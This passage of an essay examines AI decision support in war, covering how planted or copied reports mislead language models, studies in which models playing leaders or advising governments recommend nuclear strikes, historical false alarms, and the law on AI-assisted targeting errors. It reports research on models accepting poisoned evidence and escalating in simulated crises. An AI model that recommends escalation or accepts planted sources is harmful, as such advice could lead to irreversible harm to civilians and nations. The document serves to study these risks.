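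Asking a chatbot whether footage is real may not help. When Israel and Iran fought in June 2025, many people asked xAI's chatbot Grok what was real, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab found its answers inaccurate and inconsistent. Fabricated media circulated again in the 2026 Iran war.

Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. While the Pentagon withheld its investigation of Minab, outsiders relied on public videos and satellite images. A government that wanted to avoid blame could call such evidence fake, and people used to seeing forgeries might believe it.

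### Three reports or one

Planted material is especially persuasive when it seems to come from several sources. NewsGuard found that two chatbots repeated the same false claim about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and Copilot cited a site that reportedly belongs to a network of fake news sites run by the Chinese government. An analyst who consulted both chatbots would see the same false claim backed by two different sources.

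Suppose a government puts the odds of an attack tonight at 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 percent. It then receives three reports, each of which is five times more likely to appear if an attack is coming than if it is not. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by five.

| What the three reports are | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent observations | 1/20 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 6.25 to 1 | 86% |
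| Three copies of one observation | 1/20 × 5 = 1 to 4 | 20% |
| A story the enemy would plant in either case | 1/20 × 1 = 1 to 20 | 5% |

Copies of a report add no evidence to the original, because they would exist whether or not it was right. A planted story is no evidence for or against an attack if the enemy would be equally likely to spread it either way.

Even a modest suspicion that the enemy planted a report makes it considerably weaker evidence of an attack. For example, a channel might produce a report before half of all attacks and on a tenth of quiet nights. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the enemy controls the channel and would send the report whether or not it planned to attack, the report is only about twice as likely before an attack as on a quiet night. One report then raises the probability of an attack to about 10 percent, compared with 20 percent if the government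 fully trusts the channel.

An AI summary might condense the three reports to "three sources indicate preparations for an attack". A leader who reads that will naturally reason as if the answer were 86 percent. If the summary instead read "one intercepted call, relayed by three agencies", the leader would have the information needed to arrive at 20 percent.

### Whether AI systems recognise copies

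Models can mistake repeated reports for independent confirmation before a person sees the summary. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, attributed to invented news outlets. When the researchers replaced one report with three identical copies from different outlets, the share of 80 false claims accepted rose from 6 to 71 percent for Llama 3.2 and from 21 to 90 percent for phi4. A note saying that all the copies came from one wire story did not significantly change either result.

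Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, accepted 76 percent of the lies after three copies but none with the note. When the three reports were worded differently, it accepted every lie, and it still accepted 36 percent when a note identified the reports as rewrites of one story.

Software that looks for matching text does not solve this either. The detector that Metales and colleagues built found 92 percent of lightly edited copies, but none of 200 articles that an AI had rewritten. An enemy may not need to copy the articles itself. In a sample of 200,000 news articles, the detector linked 18.9 percent to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because newspapers share agency stories, owners or syndicated material. Honest editors could spread a planted story the same way.

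The best recent models can weigh related reports accurately when they know how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models puzzles in which two sources each produced three reports about a hidden fact, and told them how strongly each source's reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly as they should have. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies of a report as 2.9 independent reports. In the attack example, that error would give a probability of about 84 percent instead of 20 percent.

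In the same study, telling the two strongest models to count each source only once made their answers worse when the reports were independent. Three satellites may belong to one agency and still make separate observations, so a command that counted them as one could dismiss a genuine warning. Many real reports are only partly independent. In one of the puzzles, three overlapping reports counted as about 1.7 independent ones, which would give a probability of about 44 percent in the attack example.

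An AI model can have information about a source without using it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 scenarios with conflicting reports. Making the evidence independent changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. Yet GPT-6 Sol always switched to the source with the better record when the researchers swapped the sources' histories. A newer model is therefore not automatically better at using such information, and a military buyer would need to test the exact model with reports in the form it will receive them.

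How well a model handles fabricated data also depends on the task. *Trust, but Don't Verify (2026)* reports that six models criticised fabricated statistics when they examined a single source. When the models had to combine four sources, a source with impossible statistics influenced them nearly as much as one with valid statistics. Software that writes intelligence summaries for a headquarters also has to combine sources.

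An enemy could also forge the labels that show where information came from. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), researchers gave models wrong answers from a source and varied only its stated accuracy. Gemma adopted 1.3 percent of the wrong answers when the stated accuracy was 20 percent, and 58.6 percent when it was 90 percent. The stated accuracy had little effect on the GPT model tested. Trusting a source with a good record is reasonable, so the fault lies in a system that accepts a text's claims about its own reliability without verifying them.

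Asking several AI systems is a weak check if they have much in common. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents with the same underlying model, document collection or search tool may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages appear to. If a headquarters asks a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer, both may be relying on the same planted article.

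### Does deception justify human oversight?

Johnson argues that wider use of AI makes human involvement more important. Like Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, he thinks people cope better than software with unfamiliar situations, and he adds that AI predictions get worse when data is politicised or poisoned.

But people have long fallen for deception without AI. Before its attack in October 1973, Egypt repeatedly held exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another exercise. Egypt had in effect supplied misleading training data to human analysts. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. US intelligence circulated nearly a hundred reports from him, and the number of reports obscured their dependence on a single source. Colin Powell repeated Curveball's claims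 in his speech to the United Nations.

Johnson's own article weakens the case for relying on people alone. He warns of automation bias and thinks soldiers may follow AI recommendations even when they have information that exposes the deception. Shao and colleagues also cite research on people who fail to account for shared sources. Keeping a person in the process does not remove the software's error.

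AI can also help find fakes. When asked about the petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that he had once used a chatbot to find a conspiracy theory's only debunking, which was in Turkish. Software can search the millions of pages that Maven processes each day for repeated photographs, names and phrases, and no analyst could compare that many.

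Metales and colleagues tested a defence of this kind. They combined their text detector with a check on whether a later report added any new names, then showed each model only one report from every group of suspected copies. Without this filter, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 percent of lies. With it, phi4 accepted 9 percent when the reports were plain copies, 14 percent when they were rewrites, and 34 percent when the rewriter added invented details. The filter also reduced the share of true claims the model accepted by 2.4 percentage points. It does not protect against outlets that coordinate on a lie without copying each other, and the check for new names recognised only 17 percent of ordinary news stories that came from the same source.

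Human oversight helps protect against deception only when the person can reach evidence that the enemy does not control, such as a trusted observer, a second kind of sensor or a direct call to the other government. If the person sees only the AI's summary, the same lie can deceive both. It is better for software to trace and compare the reports while people decide which doubts are serious enough to delay action.

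### What the reviewer needs

The reviewer needs to trace each claim back to the original observation. Ten sources are not enough if they all repeat one post. The summary should show how many separate observations support each claim and which steps between the observation and the summary the staff have authenticated. It should also flag unknown origins, because software that silently counts an untraceable report as independent will exaggerate the evidence.

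The reviewer also needs sources that would be hard to manipulate in the same way. A satellite image and an intercepted call can support each other if the enemy has not staged both, but two news articles from the same region may not support each other. Commanders should arrange access to such sources before a crisis, since an officer with only ten minutes will probably use whatever is already on the screen.

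Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to wait. In the attack example, suppose a satellite will pass over the border in two hours. Its image would show preparations before 80 percent of real attacks and on 10 percent of quiet nights. If the reviewer had correctly put the probability of an attack at 20 percent, the image would raise it to 67 percent or lower it to about 5 percent. A commander who had mistaken the copies for independent reports would start from 86 percent and still be at 58 percent after an image that showed no preparations, so even a good check would not correct the error.

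Waiting is dangerous if the attack is real, and enemies can exploit caution too. A Russian campaign known as Operation Overload flooded fact-checkers with requests to debunk false material, according to *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. A similar flood could keep a headquarters busy while a real attack approached. An officer should therefore be able to delay an irreversible step without delaying every precaution. Moving aircraft away from a threatened base while waiting for the satellite pass does far less harm than bombing a neighbour because of a single story repeated in three versions.

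## AI advice on going to war and using nuclear weapons

The case for stricter limits on AI in strategic judgements, such as whether to go to war or use nuclear weapons, rests partly on how hard these decisions are to reverse. A commander who moves aircraft because of a false warning can bring them back, but a leader cannot recall a nuclear missile and can rarely end a war as easily as start one. Irreversibility alone does not separate strategic judgements from targeting, since a wrong strike on one building is just as final for the people inside. Strategic judgements are also rare, have little relevant data behind them, and depend heavily on an opponent's intentions.

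Decisions to go to war or use nuclear weapons are rare, so developers have few chances to find and correct errors in the AI that advises on them. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) compares secret codes with AI advice on going to war. If an enemy breaks a code and acts on the messages, the sender may eventually notice. If software interprets troop movements as preparations for an attack and a government strikes first, nobody can find out whether the attack would have come. A government could therefore use faulty software in several crises without discovering the fault.

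Alarms about rare events are also hard to interpret. Suppose a warning system detects every real missile attack and gives one false alarm every ten years. If real attacks came once a century, ten of every eleven alarms would be false. No state has fired nuclear missiles at another, so developers can train and test their software only on simulated attacks.

Intentions are even harder to read. Troops massing at a border may be preparing to attack, rehearsing, bluffing or expecting an attack themselves, and their government has reasons to hide which it is. Past wars may be a poor guide, but a language model may follow them anyway. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames with AI players in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened in the game. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory,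 a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

AI errors should do less damage in decisions about going to war than in targeting when there is time to catch them, and a cabinet considering war may have weeks to question an assessment. But a leader deciding whether to respond to a warning of nuclear attack may have only minutes. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and part of that time passes before the leader hears of it.

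### The false alarms of 1983 and 1979

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where officers monitored satellite data for American missile launches. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Relations between the two countries were very poor, partly because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

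Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. In later interviews, he said he had expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the satellite system was new and imperfect, and the specialists who watched its images could not see a launch. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, never found any. Petrov said afterwards that he had put the odds of a false alarm at about even. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

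Petrov's job was to judge whether the warning was valid and report to senior officers, who had other information. The Soviet leadership, not Petrov, would have decided whether to retaliate, and nobody knows what it would have done if he had confirmed the attack. His role was closer to an intelligence analyst's than a leader's, which makes the case more relevant to AI decision support, because software that assesses warnings would be doing part of his job.

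The United States had a similar scare on 9 November 1979. Screens at NORAD (the command that watches for attacks on North America) and other command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars that fed the system, found no sign of missiles, and stood down within minutes.

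### How much these cases prove

Either case alone is enough to show that a warning system can report a convincing attack that does not exist. This is a strong argument against connecting such a system directly to the missiles. However, two successes are weak evidence of how reliably people catch false alarms.

The cases also became famous because they ended well. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) raises this problem of survivorship bias about the whole nuclear record, since historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear use. If there had been ten serious alarms, and people had a one-in-four chance of failing disastrously in each, all ten would still have ended well about 6 percent of the time. The survivors might then have concluded that human judgement was dependable.

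In both cases other machines helped to correct the error, although people often remember Petrov as a man who overruled a machine. Software that compared the satellite and radar data, and took into account that five missiles would be an odd first strike, might also have identified the alarm as false. Petrov's reasoning could have failed too, because an attacker might fire a few missiles at command centres before sending the rest.

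The better lesson is that officers in both countries had access to evidence that had not passed through the faulty part of the system, and were free to doubt what the screens showed. A badly designed AI system could take away both advantages. If it combined satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports into a single figure, such as a 94 percent chance of attack, an officer in Petrov's position might never learn that the warning involved only five missiles.

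### Language models in simulated crises

Since nobody can observe a nuclear war, researchers have tested language models in invented crises. Two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model govern eight fictional countries for 14 days (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*). Soon afterwards, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave a US-China crisis near Taiwan to human experts and, separately, to models that simulated teams of experts (*Human vs. Machine*).

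Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In August, two further studies asked models for advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) made each model the adviser to a country that could destroy a defenceless rival. The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked models to recommend courses of action in 151 scenarios, including 76 crises with five options each.

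| Study | Models | Size | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base | 10 runs per model in each of 3 scenarios | None by GPT-4 or Claude 2.0, 0.1 to 0.2 percent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama, about 7 percent by GPT-4-Base |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 80 games per configuration, and 214 human experts in 48 teams | No nuclear option |
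| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games with 329 turns | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 95 percent of games, threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent |
| Touchent | Nine, including three Claude models and GPT-5.2 | 30 runs per model in each of 3 scenarios and 4 languages | Launch in 0 to 100 percent of runs, depending on model, scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight US and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 380,000 answers | Nuclear threat or use in 8 to 23 percent of answers on crises, depending on the model; use alone in under 2 percent |

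All five models in Rivera and colleagues' study escalated at the start, even when the scenario began without a conflict. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Lamparth and colleagues found that models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as experts did. But GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. Telling the models that their simulated players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

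Payne's results look far worse, with tactical nuclear weapons used in nearly every game. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which ranged from a minimal gesture to complete surrender. A side reached all-out strategic nuclear war three times, but only once by choice. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step and a simulated accident raised it to the maximum. Payne's rules gave such accidents a 5 to 15 percent chance of making any nuclear-level action more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, focuses on this rule.

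Another rule probably mattered more. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalating therefore helped a model win. League and Dawson's experiment supports this explanation. Their AI players avoided war in two versions of a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's game explains the different result.

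The rules cannot explain everything, because models behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of the deadlines. The result is still worrying, because a model tested in calm conditions may give different advice in a crisis.

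Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that training texts push models towards escalatory advice. Nuclear strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they keep their doubts private. If this affects models, it could distort their advice and also their predictions about opponents, making a rival seem readier to launch than it is.

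### What a game can show about advice

Jensen and colleagues' test is the closest to decision support, because the model recommends one of several options and someone else would decide. Its most useful finding is that the models' recommendations were often inconsistent. The researchers asked each model every question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

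Human advisers also disagree, and Jensen and colleagues did not test any for comparison. But a leader can hear five advisers disagree and cannot tell from a model's single answer that it might have been different a minute later. Running the model several times and reporting how much its answers vary would partly solve this. It would not make the advice good, since Gemini was the most consistent model on crisis questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

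Models also answered differently depending on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may be appropriate.

The language a model works in can also change its advice, though it has nothing to do with strategy. In Touchent's scenario where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a variant with an English prompt, telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English cut the rate from 93 to 37 percent. But five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs in every language. These figures do not predict what the models would tell a real government.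 Touchent presented the task as an academic game in which launching guaranteed victory without retaliation, partly because some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes.

Changing a model's settings or instructions can also make it more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a small model, Mistral-7B, to repeat part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment. Reducing the randomness of its output almost to zero lowered the average escalation score by 48 percent, and telling it to consider de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

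Ten runs per setting with one model are limited evidence for that conclusion. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and advice that avoids escalation can still be bad if it fails to deter an invasion. If fewer than 50 words in a prompt can halve a model's tendency to escalate, whoever writes the prompt has considerable influence over what the model recommends, and the leader who receives the advice may not know that the prompt exists.

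None of these studies measured how leaders respond to AI advice. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, experts and models played the same game separately, so the experts never had to decide whether to trust a model. Researchers could test this by deliberately giving experts bad AI advice during a crisis game. The existing simulations show that a model's advice can change for reasons unrelated to the crisis, but not how often that advice would change a government's decision. Models released since then may also behave differently.

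### Three views of AI in a nuclear crisis

Scholars who agree that people should decide on nuclear use disagree about where AI could help them. In Erskine's collection, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes are the most hopeful. They want leaders to have "security dilemma sensibility", an openness to the possibility that an opponent is acting out of fear and that one's own actions helped cause it. AI could search past and current events for patterns suggesting this that human analysts might miss.

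Wheeler and Holmes illustrate the idea with thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how serious the danger was. A useful AI adviser might have warned NATO beforehand how its preparations would look from Moscow. Wheeler and Holmes consider personal contact between leaders essential for trust and do not expect software to replace it.

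Payne's games offer a rough test of this proposal. In one, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, Claude described an extremely dangerous spiral and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign, because backing down would look weak. Models can evidently identify the fear Wheeler and Holmes have in mind, but doing so does not ensure restraint. Their proposal is more convincing if the AI only suggests explanations and a person decides how to respond.

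Benjamin Zala worries more about early warning. He argues that risk assessments should cover AI in warning and intelligence as well as in launch orders, and should include the systems of allies without nuclear weapons. Precise conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons add to the problem because they can threaten an opponent's nuclear forces, which makes deterrence more fragile and signals harder to interpret. Zala proposes that governments use AI-assisted warnings only for limited purposes, such as calculating how to move forces out of danger.

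This is a sensible way to reduce the harm a false alarm could do, although it does not remove the risk. An opponent who sees missile launchers leaving their bases may think an attack is coming, but governments have more time to correct that impression than to stop a missile in flight. Zala also thinks AI could be stabilising if it made states more confident that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. They would then have less reason to launch before they were sure that they were under attack.

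Luba Zatsepina expects competition for better AI in nuclear command to become an arms race that makes decisions on nuclear use less predictable and miscalculation more likely. Even a government that is careful with its own software might be unable to predict how a rival's software will classify a troop movement. Zatsepina recommends human oversight at critical stages, regular risk assessments, and exchanges of data and safety research between nuclear-armed states. The prediction of an arms race is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about incentives rather than evidence from an actual crisis.

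The three proposals are largely compatible. A government could use AI to look for signs of an opponent's fear, as Wheeler and Holmes suggest, while refusing to launch on an AI-assisted warning. The proposals would conflict if leaders began to treat the software's reading of an opponent as fact. An incorrect reading could leave a country unprepared for an attack by an opponent it thought was merely frightened, or start a war by wrongly indicating that the opponent was about to attack.

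### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political commitment, not a treaty. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar. The exceptions are Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. India repeated the principle at the UN in October 2026 (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

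The US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it statutory policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle covers the steps after the president decides, but not the analysis that leads to the decision.

Rules that cover more than the decision itself have had less support. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that connect leaders to their weapons. According to the United Nations, the resolution demanded human control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained.

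These votes show that a promise about the final decision is easier to obtain than a commitment about the systems behind it. They do not prove that nuclear-armed states want machines to control their weapons. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and a government that relies on nuclear deterrence may have objected to that.

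The United States voted against the resolution on nuclear command. On the same day, it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The US delegation said the broader resolution risked leading to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The association considers the US vote on nuclear command consistent with this view and with President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI. A year earlier, only North Korea and Russia had opposed a resolution on military AI in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

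At a UN conference in December 2026, 75 states that are committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under full human control. They also warned about AI in command systems. ETV Bharat, an Indian news site, reported that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### AI before the final decision

A president might have eight minutes to respond to a warning. In preparing the president's briefing, one program could classify the warning as an attack, a language model could summarise the enemy leader's recent speeches as preparation for war, and another program could narrow the possible responses to three. If the president then chose freely among the three, the decision would be consistent with what Biden and Xi affirmed, even though software had shaped everything the president knew. The false report about the Chinese ship led to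 aircraft being launched, although no machine had authority to give orders.

The Biden administration went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision, as well as for those that carry it out. This standard is better on paper, but an analyst could arguably meet it by approving a summary without seeing the satellite data. Müller and colleagues point out that neither the US-led Political Declaration on military AI nor the REAIM Blueprint distinguishes AI that informs a decision to go to war from AI used during a war.

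Stricter limits on AI are easiest to justify where a mistaken belief about an attack could lead directly to an irreversible act. Before launching nuclear weapons or striking first, a leader should have independent confirmation and see the original observations, such as the number of missiles. Strict limits are harder to justify for AI that translates speeches or helps verify an arms control agreement, since experts can usually check its work before anyone acts on it.

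Confirming a warning may take longer than the missiles take to arrive. AI might give a leader a few more minutes by processing the data faster, which would help if the leader used them to check the warning. States can gain much more time by changing how they deploy their weapons. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike does not have to launch on a warning, and India has long urged nuclear-armed states to take their weapons off high alert. A leader who can wait an hour can check whether the missiles are real, and radar and a telephone call may be more useful for that than a better prediction.

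## Who answers in law, and what new rules would require

A leader who starts a war on a false warning, or an officer who approves a strike on the wrong building, may have broken the law even if nobody lied. Attackers must take precautions, individuals can be guilty of war crimes, commanders can be guilty of crimes their troops commit, and states must make amends for the harm their forces unlawfully cause. No one is exempt from these rules because "the software decided". But several of the rules depend on what a person knew or could have found out, which is harder to establish when software supplied most of the information.

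### The duty to verify a target

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If they doubt whether the enemy is using a school or a house for military purposes, they must presume that it is not. The United States and Iran never ratified the protocol, but the United States accepts that customary law obliges it to take feasible precautions.

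"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Courts judge an attacker by the information reasonably available at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him.

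AI affects this standard in two opposite ways. An officer with a long list of targets and a minute for each can say that nothing more was feasible. But if software could compare 1,000 target records with recent images overnight, a force that owned the software and did not use it could hardly claim that the comparison was not feasible. The duty also covers the people who plan an attack, so it applies to a commander who sets the pace as well as to the officer who must keep up. This makes it the best legal argument against approving targets in 20 seconds. Its weakness is that a state breaches the law by failing to take a feasible precaution, but usually no individual commits a crime.

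### When a mistake is a crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or at a school that is not a military objective. Someone who sincerely believes that a school is a naval building does not intend to attack a school, and carelessness is not enough for a conviction. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went somewhat further by accepting that a person who recklessly disregards a risk to civilians can be guilty of attacking them, but it too excluded negligence.

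The two kinds of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe fall on different sides of this line. The analyst who never opens the photograph is negligent but has probably not committed a war crime. The one who notices the playground and approves the strike anyway has knowingly taken the risk. A court that accepts recklessness could convict her, but one that requires intent might not, because she could say she trusted the software over what she saw.

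A commander who approves 1,000 targets from a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time can expect about 50 strikes to hit the wrong place, but may have no reason to doubt any particular target. Criminal courts normally ask what the accused knew about a particular attack, so the commander could be nearly certain of killing people by mistake yet not be guilty of a crime. However, a state that accepted such an error rate without trying to reduce it would have trouble showing that it took every feasible precaution.

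A fatal database error occurred without AI in 1999, when a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had been looking for a Yugoslav arms agency but marked the wrong building, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake did not show the embassy's current address. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought the aircrew should not be blamed for receiving the wrong target, nor senior leaders for receiving wrong information from another agency. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. With an AI system in the chain, even more people could say they had relied in good faith on someone or something else.

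National military law can also punish faults less serious than war crimes. American courts-martial, for example, can punish dereliction of duty, which includes negligence. After US aircraft bombed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military gave sixteen service members administrative punishments. Nobody faced criminal charges, because investigators found that the crew had not known the building was a hospital.

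### Commanders and states

A commander can be guilty of war crimes committed by forces under their effective control. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, so command responsibility looks like a way to prosecute commanders who trust software blindly.

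Command responsibility requires that someone under the commander committed a crime. Software cannot commit one, and analysts who honestly believed a false label may not have done so either, so there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The doctrine applies more easily if a commander learns that analysts are approving targets they believe to be civilian and lets them continue. Armed forces can also remove a commander without proving any crime, as the US Navy does with Filler's sleeping captain. For failures of supervision that involve AI, removal is probably more realistic than a trial.

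A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes reparation if they break international law, even if no individual is found guilty. In principle, this closes the legal version of the responsibility gap, because one state is still responsible for an error spread across a database, a model and three headquarters.

In practice, states seldom admit legal liability, even when they pay compensation. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. Some relatives had already sued in the United States, naming both the government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because American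 law bars claims arising from combat in wartime, and it extended that protection to the manufacturers. A company that supplies AI for targeting could probably use a similar defence.

### A war started by mistake

The law on starting a war is separate from the law on fighting it. The UN Charter prohibits force between states except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. If an AI system reports an attack that is not happening, the facts that would justify self-defence do not exist.

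Ashley Deeks, writing in Erskine's collection, argues that a state which uses force because of an AI error has therefore probably acted unlawfully, even if an enemy caused the error by poisoning the data. The state may avoid responsibility if its mistake was honest and reasonable, or if another excuse applies, but the other excuses recognised in international law are narrow. *Force majeure*, for example, covers events that make it materially impossible for a state to comply with an obligation, and a false alarm does not make it impossible to hold fire.

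It is uncertain how far even an honest and reasonable mistake would excuse a state. The United States attacked Iranian oil platforms and claimed self-defence, citing a missile that hit a tanker and a mine that damaged a warship. In 2003 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had not proved Iran was responsible for either. It said the requirement that self-defence be necessary is strict and objective and leaves no room for discretion. On that reading, a sincere but mistaken belief that an attack occurred is no defence.

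Deeks's version is fairer to a government that was skilfully deceived and had minutes to decide, but less fair to the innocent country it bombs, which would have no claim against that government. Suppose country C plants false reports in country A's data, and A attacks country B as a result. Under a strict rule, A owes B reparation and can try to recover the money from C. If the law excuses A, B has a claim only against C, which will deny responsibility. A possible compromise is to treat a reasonable mistake as a reason not to call A an aggressor, but still require A to pay for the damage.

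If reasonableness does count, a government would need to show that it took care well before the crisis by learning how often the system raises false alarms, testing it on deceptive data, and controlling who can alter the data. Deeks's proposals on data security and contracts that give ministries access to training data serve this purpose. During the crisis, officials should look at the original observations and seek confirmation from a source that does not feed the same software. How much confirmation is reasonable depends on the time available and how much harm a mistake would do.

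The false report about the Chinese ship fails this test. If US forces had boarded the ship, the government could hardly have called its mistake reasonable, since officials found the error once they examined the intelligence closely. A mistake based on false warnings from two independent sensors, with ten minutes left to respond, would be much more likely to count as reasonable. In either case, a state using the defence would have to prove what it knew, which would be difficult without records of what the software displayed and who checked it.

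### Accountability after Minab

The legal case over the Minab school is strongest on the duty of precaution. The wall and play area had been visible in satellite images for years, an analyst had recorded the change, and attackers must presume that a school is civilian if they are in doubt. The hurry before the war is a weak excuse, because the United States chose the date. An Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) accused Iran of using children as shields, because the school served families of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Even if that were true, an attacker must still take precautions when the enemy violates the law.

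A criminal case would be much harder. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, and the reviewers apparently believed that the building was military. The most damaging report for individuals came from CNN, which said that senior commanders had bypassed alerts about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency". That suggests they knew of a risk, but a prosecutor would have to show whether they understood only that the records were old or also that one of the buildings might be a school.

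A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes, and Washington rejected the accusation. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission cannot try anyone. Its finding adds to the pressure for an explanation but does not establish who was at fault.

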